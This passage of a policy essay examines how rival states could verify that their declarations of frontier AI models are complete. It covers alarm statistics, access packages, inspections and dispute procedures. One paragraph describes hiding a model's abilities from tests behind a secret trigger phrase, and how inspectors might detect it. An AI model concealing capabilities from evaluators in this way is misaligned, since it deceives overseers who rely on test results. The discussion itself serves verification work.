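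Officials who start with different suspicions would still disagree after the sources report nothing. Someone who began at 50 per cent would end at about 17, and someone who began at 5 would end at about 1. The evidence reduces the odds by the same factor for both, but it doesn't determine their starting estimates.

### What false alarms do to the result

Real sources would sometimes raise an alarm about an honest state. A meter may be faulty, an employee may misunderstand what she saw, or an agent may invent a report. Suppose each of the three sources has a 10 per cent chance of raising an alarm when there is no hidden model, and the same chance as before when there is one.

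An honest state would then trigger at least one alarm in 27 per cent of its declarations. If it made two declarations a year, with fresh checks each time, it would have a 72 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within two years. An agreement that treated every alarm as a violation would probably not last.

One alarm should raise Washington's estimate from 20 per cent to about 31, if Washington doesn't consider which source the alarm came from. Two alarms would raise it to 73 per cent and three to 94. No alarms would lower it to about 7 per cent instead of 5, because silence is less informative when honest states sometimes set off alarms too.

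The two-alarm figure holds only if the sources are independent. If an agency hears a rumour from an engineer and the same engineer also talks to the inspectors, Washington has received one report twice. Someone has to find out where each alarm came from before Washington combines them, and the agency may be unwilling to reveal its source.

### Three packages of access

The sources the two states can use depend on how much access they grant each other. The table compares three packages and gives the strongest claim about completeness that each could support. The last column uses the invented detection rates, assumes no false alarms, and starts from a 20 per cent chance of a hidden model.

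| Package | Strongest sentence it could support | Chance of a hidden model after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and public information | "We have found no sign of an unlisted model that beats the best listed one by more than the margin." | 15% (18% under tight secrecy) |
| The same, plus signed statements, whistleblower channels and interviews | "Named officials and every large developer state that no such model exists, and none of the staff who checked the list have credibly contradicted them." | 10% (15%) |
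| The same, plus full accounting and inspections | "Every large training run we know of led to a model we have tested, and the chips we cannot account for are probably too few to train a better one from scratch." | 5% (11%) |

States could begin with the first package immediately, without negotiations. Krawec suggests adapting a database that the IAEA uses to collect public information on nuclear programmes. Its software searches for new articles, papers, announcements and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and subject, and analysts then check its work. She thinks independent researchers could build a version for AI and rates the idea as highly feasible. It could help a rival notice that a company has mentioned a model missing from its country's list, as OpenAI did several times in 2026, but it would be of little use against a ministry that never mentioned its model.

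The second package adds people who can be held accountable for what they say. A chief executive who signs a false statement could lose her job and, where the law allows, be prosecuted. Every developer's statement should answer the same specific question, such as whether it holds any model that beats a given score under the agreed test conditions. A statement that the list is complete "to the best of our knowledge" would let officials sign without asking anyone. This package would be fairly good at finding a company model that hundreds of employees use. A classified model would be harder to find, because the government hiding it would also be responsible for protecting the whistleblowers.

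*Verification for International AI Governance* warns against using checks that rely on personnel as an independent foundation for an agreement, because of security problems and doubts about reliability. It recommends them instead as a parallel system that states could set up comparatively quickly. Many of these checks could start within months, and states cannot wait long for better ones if a declaration goes out of date in half a year.

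Only the third package puts a limit on what the state could have built. It requires the most new institutions and equipment, and Krawec rates the feasibility of one of its simplest components, a complete list of the hardware in each data centre, as low. She thinks compiling these lists would need a central body with the power to demand them. Two states could perhaps exchange lists directly instead, but each would have to compel its own companies to supply them. The tools that are easiest to introduce tend to give a rival the least assurance.

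Even the sentence for the third package doesn't cover every case. "From scratch" excludes stolen models, models distilled from a rival's, and short periods of extra training. "Probably" allows for a much better training method. For these cases, the third package still depends mainly on the insiders and intelligence in the first two.

### How well the optimistic judgements hold up

Baker and colleagues argue that each of six largely independent layers of verification could eventually be enough by itself, once engineers have built and tested the hardware-based layers. If the six layers were fully independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, one violation in 64 would escape them all on average.

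Insiders also make the hardware checks harder to defeat, because tampering requires extra people who might talk. However, the layers can fail together, since a state that confined a project to a small, loyal team might evade whistleblowers, interviews and human intelligence. If that team used a stolen model on hidden chips, devices in known data centres would not detect the work either. Such a project would make a capability declaration false, though it would not refute Baker and colleagues, whose claim covers only large-scale uses of compute.

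Their argument is therefore most convincing for a frontier model that a state trains itself, and much less convincing for the case in the fourth row of the coverage table.

*Verification for International AI Governance* reaches a similar conclusion. It rates rules on data-centre computations as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, and says elsewhere that a few years may be enough. Devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work, while new features inside chips would take years to design and spread. Some of the report's assumptions should make verification harder, such as that developers can split training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve quickly.

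Verifying that computations follow rules differs from verifying that a declaration is complete. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that a state can give a credible account of what one team does but will struggle to show that no other team exists. It also considers how much the remaining 20 per cent should matter if a perfect verification system covers 80 per cent of a state's computing hardware. For a capability declaration, it could matter a great deal. If the state's leading developer used a fifth of the country's chips, the unmonitored fifth could support a rival project of the same size.

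Even tests of a known model could miss some of its abilities, because a state could lock them behind a secret phrase. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that inspectors might catch this by training small models with the state's code on familiar data. If the small models learned much faster than expected, the declared model should have scored higher than it did. It is unclear whether even skilled reviewers with full access would catch every attempt to hide abilities.

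Plan A instead accepts that some chips will remain hidden, at most a percentage point or two by its estimate, and designs the agreement so that a covert project of that size would be unlikely to overtake the legal ones. The post on Astral Codex Ten says that the technology to monitor the legal data centres would take one or two years to get ready. This is more optimistic than the five-year rating, although the two concern somewhat different systems. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, says he has recommended grants to organisations developing the technology, so he probably knows the work well but may also be inclined to think well of it.

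An exchange of declarations would not give two states Plan A's powers over the chip supply, but they could still follow its example and allow for chips they cannot locate. If inspectors thought a model trained on those chips could be at most four points better than the best listed model, the states could set the margin δ at five points. This would make the declaration easier to support but less precise, since five points is more than four months of progress.

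All of these judgements depend on governments spending money and political effort before an agreement exists, so they are better read as estimates of what states could achieve than as forecasts. The optimists also agree that the strongest methods are not ready, so two states that wanted to exchange declarations in 2026 would have to choose between the first two packages.

### The case for doing much less

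A sceptic could accept everything above and still doubt that full accounting is worthwhile, because the models that would be hardest to find are also attractive ones to hide. A state that wanted a six-month advantage over its rival could steal or retrain a model and keep it on a few hundred chips. Accounting for millions of other chips would then cost a great deal without revealing the hidden model, and the clean result might make the rival too confident.

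The history of arms control also gives the sceptic some support. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a pessimistic reading of that history, in which states have never significantly restrained a strategically important military technology that had no substitute. A declaration is less demanding than restraint, since both sides could keep building whatever they liked. But it would reveal information, and a government may benefit from its rival's uncertainty. If Beijing overestimated a secret American programme, Washington might prefer not to correct the mistake.

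Perhaps the best objection is that these checks are too intrusive for a voluntary exchange of test scores. Neither government would have promised to limit its AI, and either could stop sending declarations at any time. Yet both would have to admit foreign inspectors to data centres, expose parts of their companies' work and promise not to prosecute employees who reported to outsiders. If the checks leaked a training method, the exchange could do more harm than the mistaken estimates it was meant to prevent.

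According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, the great powers accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without verification partly because they thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten their security seriously. But they took decades to agree on a chemical weapons ban, because they first wanted a way to verify compliance. A sceptic would put an exchange of test scores closer to the biological weapons case.

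The comparison only partly supports the sceptic, because the Soviet Union went on to run a huge secret weapons programme while party to the biological convention. But the objection about proportion holds if the exchange informs governments without changing what they do. If Washington would treat a Chinese declaration as one more report alongside its own intelligence, the second package is about as much checking as is justified. The third becomes reasonable if a government would give something up because of the scores, for example by delaying a military project or slowing its own AI development, because a hidden model could then leave it badly exposed. The two states should therefore decide how they will use the declarations before they negotiate inspections.

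A sceptic could reply that governments rarely know in advance how much they will rely on a number. This is a good reason to start with modest checks and keep the records that stricter checks would need.

### What to do with an ambiguous finding

In the invented example, Washington estimates a 31 per cent chance of a hidden model after one alarm. That is too high to ignore, but more than two in three accusations made on that basis would be wrong. Baker and colleagues discuss how inspectors could respond to such evidence in increasingly costly and confrontational steps.

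The easiest step is for one state to ask the other. The United States might send China a question such as "Which model did this training run produce?", and China would have a fixed time to answer, perhaps two weeks. Baker and colleagues point to the permanent commissions of experts that have handled such questions in arms control. Regular meetings help because they make questions look routine. The experts also need enough access to their own government to get an answer, which may be difficult when the question concerns a classified programme.

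Some answers will reveal an honest mistake. A company may have tested a model with the wrong settings, or told its government about a better version only after the declaration had gone out. The agreement should let states correct such errors without penalty, or officials who discover one will be tempted to conceal it. But states could abuse this. Syria amended its chemical weapons declaration many times, and important items were still missing. One solution is to waive the penalty only if the state submits the correction before anyone asks about the missing model, and to require an explanation of how the error happened. A late correction, or a third one within a year, could lead to closer checks.

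If the answers don't settle the matter, inspectors can investigate the site, company or training run more closely, for example by re-running more of its records, interviewing more of its staff or assigning extra analysts. Baker and colleagues note that the burden of such an investigation also gives states a reason to keep careful records.

In the example, suppose a focused investigation has a 60 per cent chance of confirming a real hidden model and a 5 per cent chance of confirming one that does not exist. If the investigation confirmed the alarm, Washington's estimate would rise from 31 per cent to about 84 per cent. If it found nothing, the estimate would fall to about 16 per cent, which is lower than before the alarm. An honest state would therefore usually gain from cooperating.

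Inspection on request works better if requests are routine, because otherwise each request amounts to an accusation. Each side could have a fixed number of requests a year and use them whether or not it suspects anything. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did this, at first giving the United States and the Soviet Union 20 short-notice inspections each a year. For AI, a request might cover one training record, one model or one building.

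A state's refusal to admit inspectors would be suspicious but would not prove much. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared they would expose how his regime protected itself, according to research cited in *Verification for International AI Governance*. A government might similarly refuse entry to a data centre because the site also handles intercepted communications. Before treating the refusal as evidence of a hidden model, a rival state should offer another way to answer the same question, such as a test in a sealed room or a visit by inspectors from a neutral country.

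Inspectors could also ask for more information than usual. Baker and colleagues suggest letting tests return more than "yes" or "no" and gradually allowing more people to examine the records, beginning with the accused state's own employees. In the end, inspectors might read the code. This would probably resolve many doubts, but a company would have good reason to object, because a few kilobytes can be enough to reveal an algorithm.

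It may also be unclear whether the government or a company is at fault when a model is missing from the declaration. Baker and colleagues would use reporting duties to help tell which. A government should usually learn of a violation on its territory before foreign inspectors do. If it reports the company, it probably was not involved. If it doesn't report a model it ought to have known about, the rival has reason to suspect it was involved.

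The harshest steps that Baker and colleagues list are a temporary shutdown of the suspect data centres and partial penalties, which are meant to stop a state from committing many small violations that are each too ambiguous to punish in full. Both make sense for an agreement that bans dangerous training, but in an exchange of scores the violation might be a clerical error, and a shutdown would cost the company enormous sums.

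Withdrawal is a more suitable last resort. If serious questions remained unanswered, the rival could suspend its own declarations, then end the exchange after a notice period of perhaps three months. It would keep what it had learned from earlier declarations, though at the present pace of AI progress that information would soon be out of date. The notice period would give the other side a final chance to answer. If the agreement kept inspection requests made before the notice in force, the period would also make it harder for a dishonest state to avoid an inspection by leaving the day before.
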